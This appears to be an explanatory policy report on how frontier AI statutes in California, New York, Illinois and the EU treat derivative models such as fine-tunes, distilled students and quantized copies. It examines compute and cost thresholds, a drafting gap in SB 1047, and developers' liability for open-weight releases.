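# Frontier AI laws that cover distilled, fine-tuned and other derivative models

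## How models are made from other models, and why the law has to say which ones count

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. The state laws require developers to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

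All three states define a "frontier model" by the computation used to train it, which must exceed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). That works well enough for a model that a company trains from scratch. But many models are derivatives of an earlier one. Developers copy or change the earlier model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. Legislators who use the 10^26 threshold have to decide whether the law covers derivative models, and whether the original developer or the modifier (a different company that changed the model) is responsible for them.

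### Training runs, operations and the 10^26 line

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. At the start of a training run the weights are random. The developer's computers feed in text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), compare each prediction with the token that actually followed, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Each multiplication or addition in this process is one operation. The statutes use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which means arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point.

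The total is easy to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the line. (Many large models use only some of their weights on any given token, and then only those enter the sum.)

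Lawmakers use this number as a proxy for what a model can do, which is harder to measure. The two are linked by scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve predictably as developers add computation, data and weights. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper, draws on an argument by the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that training computation is a good first filter because it correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than the other inputs. A developer can also do the sum above before it buys any computing time, which mattered to California's legislature. A provision in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour tests that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

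The threshold of 10^26 training operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. As Heim and Koessler recount in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the order required companies with models above that threshold to notify the government, test the models for dangerous behaviour and secure the weights. A later administration rescinded the order, but the states kept the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

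Few models are above the threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note from July, puts the current number at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written in April 2025, gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. Other people can also copy, modify or learn from each of these models.

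*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the use of computation as a stand-in for risk "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Heim and Koessler report the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that computation is a questionable proxy for risk and that any fixed line may soon be out of date. California's legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the statute's findings that their models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, in which case the state might need another law. Derivative models could bring that risk sooner, because a small company can build on a model that a large one has already paid to train.

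### Eight ways to make one model from another

The parent in each example below is the trillion-weight model above. The methods differ in whether the new model contains the parent's weights and in how many operations its maker has to run, and both differences matter for a statute. The figures are rough estimates from the same rule of thumb.

Copying is the simplest case. Anyone who has the weights file can duplicate it, and the copy is the same model, with no new training. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, only the company or someone who steals them can copy the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify, so there may be thousands of copies on machines the developer doesn't know about.

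Quantization copies all of a model's weights in rounded form. Storing each weight in fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, shrinks the parent's file from about two terabytes to half a terabyte and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, with some loss of accuracy. Some methods choose the rounding by running sample text through the model. Processing a million tokens this way would take about 2 × 10^18 operations, a sixty-millionth of the number used to train the parent.

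Pruning removes weights, or whole layers of them, that contribute little to a model's output, and keeps the parent's other weights. The removal takes almost no computation, but a pruned model usually performs worse until its developer trains it further. That training can range from a short fine-tuning run to one that takes several percent of the computation that went into training the parent.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them number by number. This tends to work when the models share an ancestor, such as two versions of the same open-weight model, one tuned for mathematics and the other for French. The merged model inherits from both. Averaging two trillion-weight models takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, roughly as many as one parent uses to predict one token. Merging involves no training, so under a law that counts training operations, there is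 almost nothing to count.

Fine-tuning is further training that slightly changes the weights of an already trained model. A modifier that wants a medical assistant might train the parent model on 100 million tokens of clinical questions and answers, using 6 × 10^20 operations, or 1/200,000 of the computation in the original run. Training it on a trillion tokens of new text would use 6 × 10^24 operations, about 5 percent of the original. In a common variant, the modifier freezes the old weights, trains a small add-on file that adjusts them, and distributes only the add-on. Even a small amount of computation can matter a good deal, because a short fine-tune can be enough to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

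Reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first long training run on general text, also starts from the existing weights. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training reinforces whatever led to better grades. Developers use this method to produce models that reason through long problems. It is expensive because the model has to generate all those attempts before it can be trained on them. The cost can be well under one percent of the cost of pre-training or, in the most ambitious projects, of the same order of magnitude. The original developer usually does this work before release, so a law that counted only the pre-training run could miss a large part of what went into the product.

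Distillation is different because the new model does not inherit its parent's weights. The developer trains one model, the student, on material supplied by another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers, and trains the student to produce the same answers. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also use its internal signals, such as the probability it gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. An early print of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, gave a workable definition of distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

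Two features of distillation cause problems for lawmakers. The cost of training the student depends mainly on the student's size, not on what the teacher cost. Distillation also needs only the teacher's answers, so a company can distil a competitor's model through its ordinary paid interface without holding its weights. Developers often start with a small open-weight model and train it on the teacher's answers, in which case the student derives from both models.

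A company can add tools to a model without changing its weights or using any more training computation. It might connect the model to a search engine, a program that runs code, or software that feeds the model's output back in so that it can work through a long task in steps. The resulting system may do things that the model alone could not.

### A capable student below the line

Suppose a company uses the parent, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, as the teacher for a student with 50 billion weights, a twentieth as many as the parent. The company first trains the student on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. It then has the teacher write 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to chemistry problems, and training the student on them takes another 3 × 10^22. The student's training comes to about 3 percent of 10^26 operations.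 If a regulator also counted the roughly 2 × 10^23 operations the teacher used to write the solutions, the total would still be less than a thirtieth of the 10^26 line.

Suppose that a teacher model scores 85 percent on a hard chemistry test and its student scores 80, while a model of the student's size that never saw the teacher's solutions scores 60. (These scores are invented.) Under a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the teacher's developer has to publish its reports, but the student's developer has no such duty if it has trained nothing larger, even though the two models are only five points apart on the subject that worries the legislature. Computation was a fair proxy for the teacher's ability because the teacher needed that much training to reach it. The student closed most of the gap by learning from the teacher's solutions, so the computation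 used to train the student is a poor guide to its ability.

A fine-tuned copy of the parent raises a different problem, because whether it counts depends on whose operations go into the sum. The modifier used 6 × 10^20 operations, far below any threshold, but training the released model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

American legislators have tried three approaches to such cases. California's SB 1047 defined a class of "covered model derivatives", which included copies and lightly modified versions of a large model, and gave the original developer obligations relating to them. Its successor, SB 53, adds the computing operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to those used in the original training run. New York's RAISE Act as passed counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, whatever its size, if the computation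 for it cost more than $5 million, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate.

### The laws as of December 2026

Only SB 53 is in force. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill that replaced New York's original text, and it is now chapter 96 of 2026, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracker page *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). To prepare for the law's start date, the state opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois used the same template and added a yearly outside audit, which starts in 2028 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

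New York lawmakers have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" that would also cover developers whose total spending on models passed $1 billion within a three-year period, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its first version would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November under which more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill was still being revised at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

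| Law | Treatment of derivative models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Named class of derivatives | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Cumulative count | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act as passed | Lineage test for distilled models, with a $5 million cost floor | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; the amended text replaced it on 27 March 2026 |
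| New York amended RAISE Act | Cumulative count, in California's wording | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Definitions close to those of SB 53 | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

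## How SB 1047 sorted copies, fine-tuned versions and new models

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Section 22602 of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), divides models into three groups. Whoever trains a "covered model" has all of the bill's safety duties. A "covered model derivative" is a copy of a covered model, sometimes with changes, and the developer of the covered model has some duties for that too. The bill does not cover any other models.

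SB 1047's categories were clear for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, until a late amendment put the same condition into two definitions when it belonged in only one. Read literally, the final wording leaves out most fine-tuned models.

### What counts as a covered model, and what counts as a derivative

A developer can create a covered model either by training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The developer calculates the cost from its reasonable estimate of the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, not from what it actually paid. A company that owns its chips therefore calculates the cost the same way as one that rents them, and a later fall in prices doesn't change the status of a model that already qualified.

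For the trillion-weight parent in the earlier examples, 3 × 10^25 operations is enough for further training on about 5 trillion tokens, a quarter as much text as its original training used. The medical fine-tune in those examples used a fifty-thousandth of those 3 × 10^25 operations.

The derivative class has four limbs, and each of them starts from a copy of a covered model:

- an unmodified copy;
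- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to a cost condition that causes most of the trouble below;
- a copy combined with other software.

Most of the methods described earlier fit somewhere on this list. Quantizing a covered model, or pruning it without further training, changes it without fine-tuning. Connecting a covered model to a search engine combines it with other software. Merging two covered models probably counts as a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, though the result is not specifically a copy of either one.

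Add-on files are harder to classify. The bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model, or of a derivative, by exposing it to additional data. Someone who trains only an add-on hasn't adjusted the parent model's weights, at least not literally, and could argue that the result is a copy combined with other software. The classification matters because only the fine-tuning category has thresholds for computing operations and cost.

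### What changes at 3 × 10^25

This threshold determines who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. A modifier that stays below it has no duties under the bill, and the original developer keeps whatever duties it has for derivatives. A modifier that reaches it, and whose run costs more than $10 million, has made a new covered model. The bill defines a developer as a person who performs "the initial training of a covered model", and a large enough fine-tune counts as initial training. The modifier therefore becomes a developer and must hire an outside auditor every year and prepare a written safety protocol. Some of these duties start before training, so the modifier has to estimate the size and cost of its run in advance.

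The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, likewise states that responsibility "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model" at the threshold.

Only the modifier's own operations count towards the threshold, not the parent model's 1.2 × 10^26 or any fine-tuning that somebody else did in between. Nathan Calvin explained the reason in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. An open-source model may have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so a company that modifies it can't know the total.

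This rule can miss further training that is split between companies. If one company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a covered model and a second company adds another 2 × 10^25 to the result, the model has had 4 × 10^25 operations of further training, but neither company is a developer. Calvin expected common-law standards to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the line. That may well be right for companies acting together, but those standards would not cover two unrelated companies that improve the same open-weight model one after the other. It is also unclear whether the resulting model is still a derivative of the original, because the definition does not specify whether the 3 × 10^25 limit applies to each run or to the sum.

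A smaller mismatch concerns which model the fine-tuning starts from. The definition of "developer" includes someone who fine-tunes a covered model or a derivative of one, while the definition of "covered model" mentions only fine-tuning a covered model. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning someone else's quantized copy of a covered model would therefore fit the definition of "developer" but could argue that it hadn't made a covered model.

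### How the drafters arrived at these numbers

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between 7 February and 3 September 2024. The bill's treatment of derivatives changed substantially three times.

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "derivative model" as a model that is a derivative of another model, which is circular. It gave two examples: a modified or unmodified copy, and a combination with other software. It excluded any model that was "entirely independently trained". The bill set no upper limit on modification, so a company could have doubled the parent model's training and still called the result a derivative. Companies would have had a reason to do this, because the heaviest duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives.

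The Assembly committee found an even simpler way to exploit this. Because a derivative didn't have to belong to a different company, a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt.

By 5 June the bill no longer counted a modified model as a derivative if the modifier used more than 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. The commentator thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, put this change under the heading "The Big Fix". For the parent in the earlier examples, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 3 × 10^25. For a parent trained with 10^27 operations it would be 2.5 × 10^26, more than a whole frontier run. To apply the limit, a modifier had to know how many operations the original developer had used, which developers often keep to themselves.

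The June committee amendments replaced the share of the parent model's compute with a flat 3 × 10^25 operations. They also rewrote the bill to refer to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and made developers responsible for both, which closed the copying loophole. A flat number is easier to apply because it is the same for every parent model, but it becomes a smaller share as parent models grow, falling from 30 percent of the compute for a 10^26 model to 3 percent for a 10^27 model.

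The committee expressed doubts about this threshold in its own analysis. The original developer had to answer for a model's safety through further training of up to nearly a third of the original computation, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". It compared the size of GPT-4's training run with the amount of fine-tuning that starts to change a model's behaviour. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance to customers was that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million. The comparison is loose, since a change in behaviour is usually harmless and may be as small as a new tone of voice, but it does show that the 3 × 10^25 threshold only determines when somebody else takes over responsibility,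 not when a safe model becomes unsafe.

The California Legislature's 3 July print of SB 1047 defined a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with a quantity "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 as a derivative. Every fine-tuned version of a covered model therefore met at least one definition, and one fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 met both. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described the derivative class that month without mentioning cost, because the definition had no cost test.

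The August amendments added the cost floor. Calvin presented it as protection for open-source developers, saying that a person who uses less than $10 million worth of computation to fine-tune a covered model "is not considered a 'developer' under the bill". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that both definitions included the floor by 22 August, and both houses passed the bill in that form a week later.

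### The fine-tunes that fall in neither class

Calvin's explanation requires the $10 million floor only in the definition of a covered model. A modifier that spends less than that then hasn't made a new covered model, and its version stays a derivative. But the drafters also put the same words in the definition of a derivative. The final text covers a copy fine-tuned with a quantity of computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this gives the following result:

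| Size of the fine-tuning run | Costs more than $10 million | Costs $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Neither |
| 3 × 10^25 operations or more | New covered model | Neither |

The bill does not address any case in the right-hand column. For the small runs in the top row, this does not affect the modifier, who isn't a developer on any reading. But the original developer's duties for derivatives would no longer extend to cheaply fine-tuned versions. This is perverse because an unmodified copy of a covered model is a derivative, while the same model after a short fine-tune that removes its refusals is not. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" even mentions the removal of safeguards.

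Several arguments could bring the cheap fine-tunes within the law. One is that, grammatically, "the cost of which" might refer to the 3 × 10^25 operations and not to the modifier's own fine-tuning run. The clause would then cover every smaller fine-tune for as long as 3 × 10^25 operations would cost more than $10 million. But the same phrase appears in the definition of a covered model. On this reading, that definition would exclude every fine-tune once 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, even a fine-tune that cost $50 million.

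Another argument is that a fine-tuned copy nearly always falls under the fourth limb, as a copy "combined with other software", because almost every model in use runs inside some other program. The wording allows this, since the bill refers to a fine-tuned "copy". But this reading would also make heavily fine-tuned models derivatives of their parents, and it would make the fine-tuning limb almost redundant. Courts are usually reluctant to read a clause that way.

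The best argument for treating a $1,000 fine-tune as a derivative is probably that Section 7 of the bill directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the bill's history makes the purpose clear enough. A court would quite likely have agreed and regarded the cost condition as a drafting mistake, but because of the veto, no court had to decide.

Runs in the bottom right of the table are harder to classify. Someone who fine-tunes with 4 × 10^25 very cheap operations isn't a developer, because the run falls below the cost floor, but the resulting model isn't a derivative either, because the run exceeds the operation limit. The bill's purpose doesn't clearly settle such cases, because the floor was meant to spare people who spent little on modifying a model, while the limit was meant to spare original developers once someone else had done a great deal of further training.

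Neither gap seems to have drawn public comment while the bill was pending, and summaries of the clause varied a good deal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated both conditions as the legislature had written them. Inside Global Tech turned the ceiling into a minimum, so that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations. Pillsbury left out both numbers and counted a fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, which is roughly what the drafters must have meant. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reported that the August amendment exempted fine-tuned covered models that cost less than $10 million, which correctly describes the modifier's position. The drafters could have avoided the problem by defining a derivative as any fine-tuned copy that isn't itself a covered model.

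### What $10 million buys

The price of computation determines how much fine-tuning the bill's literal wording covers, but the bill doesn't specify a price. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak, one chip-hour yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations. If the chip also rents for $2 an hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^24 operations, and a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million.

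At that price, the derivative provision, read literally, covers only training runs of between 7.2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. For the trillion-weight parent, that is 1.2 to 5 trillion tokens of further training. The medical fine-tune costs about $830, or about 1/12,000 of the $10 million minimum. Even the trillion-token fine-tune, at $8.3 million, falls below that minimum.

The Assembly committee's analysis provides a rough check. It assumed that 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, so $10 million would buy at most 10^25 operations. That is close to the estimate above and corresponds to a rent of $1.44 per chip-hour. The band changes with the rent as follows, assuming the same chip and the same 40 percent.

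| Rent per chip-hour | Operations that $10 million buys | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tunes that literally count as derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 4.8 × 10^24 | $62.5 million | 4.8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | 7.2 × 10^24 | $41.7 million | 7.2 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10^25 | $20.8 million | 1.4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.48 | 3 × 10^25 | $10 million | None |
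| $0.40 | 3.6 × 10^25 | $8.3 million | None, and runs from 3 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 fall in neither class |

Only the price per operation matters, so a newer chip that does five times the work for the same $2 an hour has the same effect as a rent of 40 cents an hour. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations also lowers the price per operation, because the bill counts both the same and many chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. An older parent would stay a covered model, because the bill fixes its cost at the start of its own training. Cheaper computation would therefore narrow the literal band until it was empty, and then open up the gap for large but cheap runs.

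Inflation would have widened that gap a little further. From 2026, the bill would have adjusted the dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model every year, but not the $10 million in the definition of a derivative. After one year of 3 percent inflation, a run of more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have had to cost over $10.3 million to create a new covered model.

### What the state agency could reset from 2027

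The bill directed California's Government Operations Agency to issue new operation thresholds for original training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm (mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in certain ways), thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the thresholds. If the agency issued none, the 2024 numbers stayed in force.

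The Assembly committee had wanted this because it thought the threshold of 10^26 operations could prove too high or too low. Better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and checking them all would waste effort when models a thousand times larger existed. The committee also expected evidence to accumulate on how little fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

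The agency could not change the dollar amounts, however, and Calvin advertised this as a guarantee that small fine-tuning runs "will never produce obligations under the bill". Together with the misplaced floor, this restriction could have defeated the agency's purpose if it had found small fine-tunes to be dangerous and lowered the compute threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^24 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs $1.4 million. Runs between 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24 operations would have exceeded the new limit for derivatives but cost too little to create a covered model. Under the literal definition, no fine-tune could have been a derivative, since none could stay under 10^24 operations and also cost more than $10 million. The legislature would have had to fix the definition before the agency could safely lower the threshold.

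### Why a distilled student was neither a copy nor a fine-tune

A distilled student with its own weights fell outside the bill altogether, and not through a drafting slip. All four parts of the derivative definition require a copy of a covered model, and the 50-billion-weight student in the earlier example contains none of the teacher's weights. It isn't a fine-tune either, because fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a covered model or derivative, and the teacher's weights don't change while it writes out its chemistry solutions. The student could only be a covered model in its own right, but its training came to about 3 percent of the threshold.

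The answer would be different if the student's weights had come from the teacher. A company that prunes a covered model to a twentieth of its size and then trains what remains on the original model's answers has fine-tuned a copy of that model, or at least part of one. The bill could therefore treat two students of the same size and ability differently because of where their weights came from.

The first draft, from February 2024, might have covered more distilled models because it didn't rely on operations alone. Its definition of a covered model included any model that one could reasonably expect to perform about as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A very good student could have met that test, but its developer would have had a reason to argue that a model trained on the teacher's answers wasn't "entirely independently trained" and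 was therefore a derivative, exempt from the main duties. In the print of 16 April, the California Legislature narrowed the test to models trained with a *quantity of computing power* large enough to make one expect such performance. That wording suits distillation poorly, because the student performs well despite using little computing power. The performance test was gone by July.

One passage in the final bill comes close to covering distillation. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol that described how its tests address the possibility that someone uses the model, or a derivative of it, to modify models after training or to "create another covered model" in a way that could lead to critical harm. The drafters added an early form of this requirement in April and kept it in every later version. A teacher that writes training material for another model is being used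 to create it, but the word "covered" meant that developers had to address a teacher that helps train another model above 10^26 operations, and not one that trains a small student. Where the requirement did apply, it only obliged the teacher's developer to describe a testing procedure.

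## What SB 1047 asked of the original developer for other people's versions

SB 1047 gave the developer of a covered model duties for its derivatives too, including versions that other people had made and the developer could no longer see or shut down. In section 22603 of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) limits some of these duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer" and applies others to every derivative.

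### Duties that ended with control

Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and any copies of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. Copies on other people's machines were not included. The developer also had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These duties, too, covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

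| Duty in section 22603 | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | Those the developer controlled |
| Capability to shut down | Those the developer controlled |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | Those the developer controlled |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Those the developer controlled |
| Written protocol with tests for derivatives and later modifications | All |
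| Reasonable care over safeguards against critical harm | All |
| No use or release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Reasonable care to make harms attributable to the model | All |

A company can shut down or guard a model only while it has access to the machines the model is on. It can test the model, build in safeguards and decide whether to release it before anyone else has the weights, so the bill could require these steps even for versions that did not exist yet.

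The bill did not define "controlled". If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service and the result stays on the developer's servers, the developer presumably controls it, even though the version belongs to the customer. It is less clear whether a developer controls weights it has licensed to a cloud provider under a contract that lets it withdraw them.

The phrase also made it unclear when one of the yearly duties ended. A developer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance each year for as long as the covered model, or a derivative it controlled, remained in public use. If the developer of an open-weight model took down its own copies while thousands of others stayed in use, it could argue that the statements were no longer due, because the remaining copies were derivatives it didn't control.

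### A release of open weights, followed through

Suppose the developer of the trillion-weight parent from the earlier examples publishes its weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $1,000 on fine-tuning, and uses the resulting model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The bill counted damage on that scale from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm."

Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, which it then had to publish (with redactions) and follow. The protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and explain how those tests dealt with later modifications. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place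 and to make critical harms traceable to the model, though the tracing duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". That limit matters for derivatives because a stranger who runs a model on private hardware may leave little to trace.

The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, so a developer could hardly have relied on the model's refusals. It would have had to find out what the model could do without them. If the model could help to bring down a power grid, the safe choices would have been to train that ability out more thoroughly or to keep the weights private.

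Under a literal reading of the misplaced $10 million condition, this $1,000 fine-tune would not count as a derivative, but the developer would still have had to plan for such fine-tunes. Its protocol had to assess "post-training modifications", a separately defined term that includes fine-tuning and has no minimum cost. The Attorney General could also have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, since the stranger could not have made the fine-tune without it.

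After the attack, the developer had no duty to shut down the stranger's copy, and no way to do so. If it was still offering the weights for download, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would probably have required it to stop, because it now knew of the danger. Whether it had to report the attack is less clear. The stranger's version was outside its control, so the 72-hour reporting duty applied only if the attack counted as an incident "affecting the covered model" itself.

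### What the Attorney General could sue for

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Senator Wiener stressed this in his July letter to two investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), and contrasted it with ordinary negligence law, under which any injured person can sue. The bill left negligence claims in place, so the grid's operator could also have brought one. The stranger had no duties under the bill but could still face prosecution and civil claims under other laws.

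The Attorney General would have had to prove a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, not just damage. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

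For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. At the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour, the parent model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations cost about $167 million, so a first penalty would be at most about $17 million and a later one about $50 million. A court could also award monetary damages, and the $600 million in damage was a larger exposure than either penalty. It could add punitive damages where California law allows them.

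The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The developer therefore could not have used its licence to make everyone who downloaded the weights cover its losses from these claims.

Supporters disagreed about what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred. Brookings reported that the August amendments, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, allowed suits only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. But thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read this condition as applying to penalties and not to injunctions. The text supports thezvi, because the penalties clause requires harm or an imminent threat and the injunctions clause does not. The power to seek an injunction before harm was important for open weights, since a court can stop a company from publishing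 a file but cannot retrieve the copies afterwards.

### Public information, other software and the stranger's own contribution

The bill excluded three kinds of harm from "critical harm", and the developer in the example would have tried all of them.

One exclusion covered harm from information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If the stranger's version only repeated instructions from published manuals, the developer would not have been responsible. Because the exclusion applied to information, it would have helped the developer much less if the model had carried out the intrusion itself.

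The information also had to be available from a source other than a covered model or a derivative, so a developer couldn't point to a rival's covered model that gave the same answers. But it could apparently point to a model outside the bill. If someone had distilled a small model from the parent and put it online, and that model gave the same instructions, the developer could have argued that the information was now public. Each capable model below the threshold would then have narrowed the responsibility of the companies above it, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

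Another exclusion applied when a covered model was combined with other software, including other models, and did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. Suppose the stranger attacked the grid with an existing intrusion program and used the model only to translate the program's menus. It would have worked just as well without the model, so the developer would not have been responsible. If the model had found the weakness that the program exploited, the exclusion would not have applied.

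Neither of these exclusions covers what a stranger adds through training. The stranger might have fine-tuned the model on private documents about the grid's control systems, and all the dangerous knowledge might have come from those documents. Training data isn't software, so the developer would have had to rely on the last exclusion, for harm that its "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, predicts that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The developer would have argued that the stranger could have started from any other capable open-weight model. The Attorney General would have answered that the parent model supplied the skill needed to use the documents in an attack. The court would have needed expert evidence on how good the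 alternatives were at the time.

### Could anyone answer for modifications they had not seen?

Several of the most detailed objections date from the first week of August 2024, and the legislature's last amendments dealt with some of them before the bill reached the governor. Fortune (2024) listed opponents including former Google Brain head Andrew Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Opponents said developers feared legal liability for how customers deployed or modified their models.

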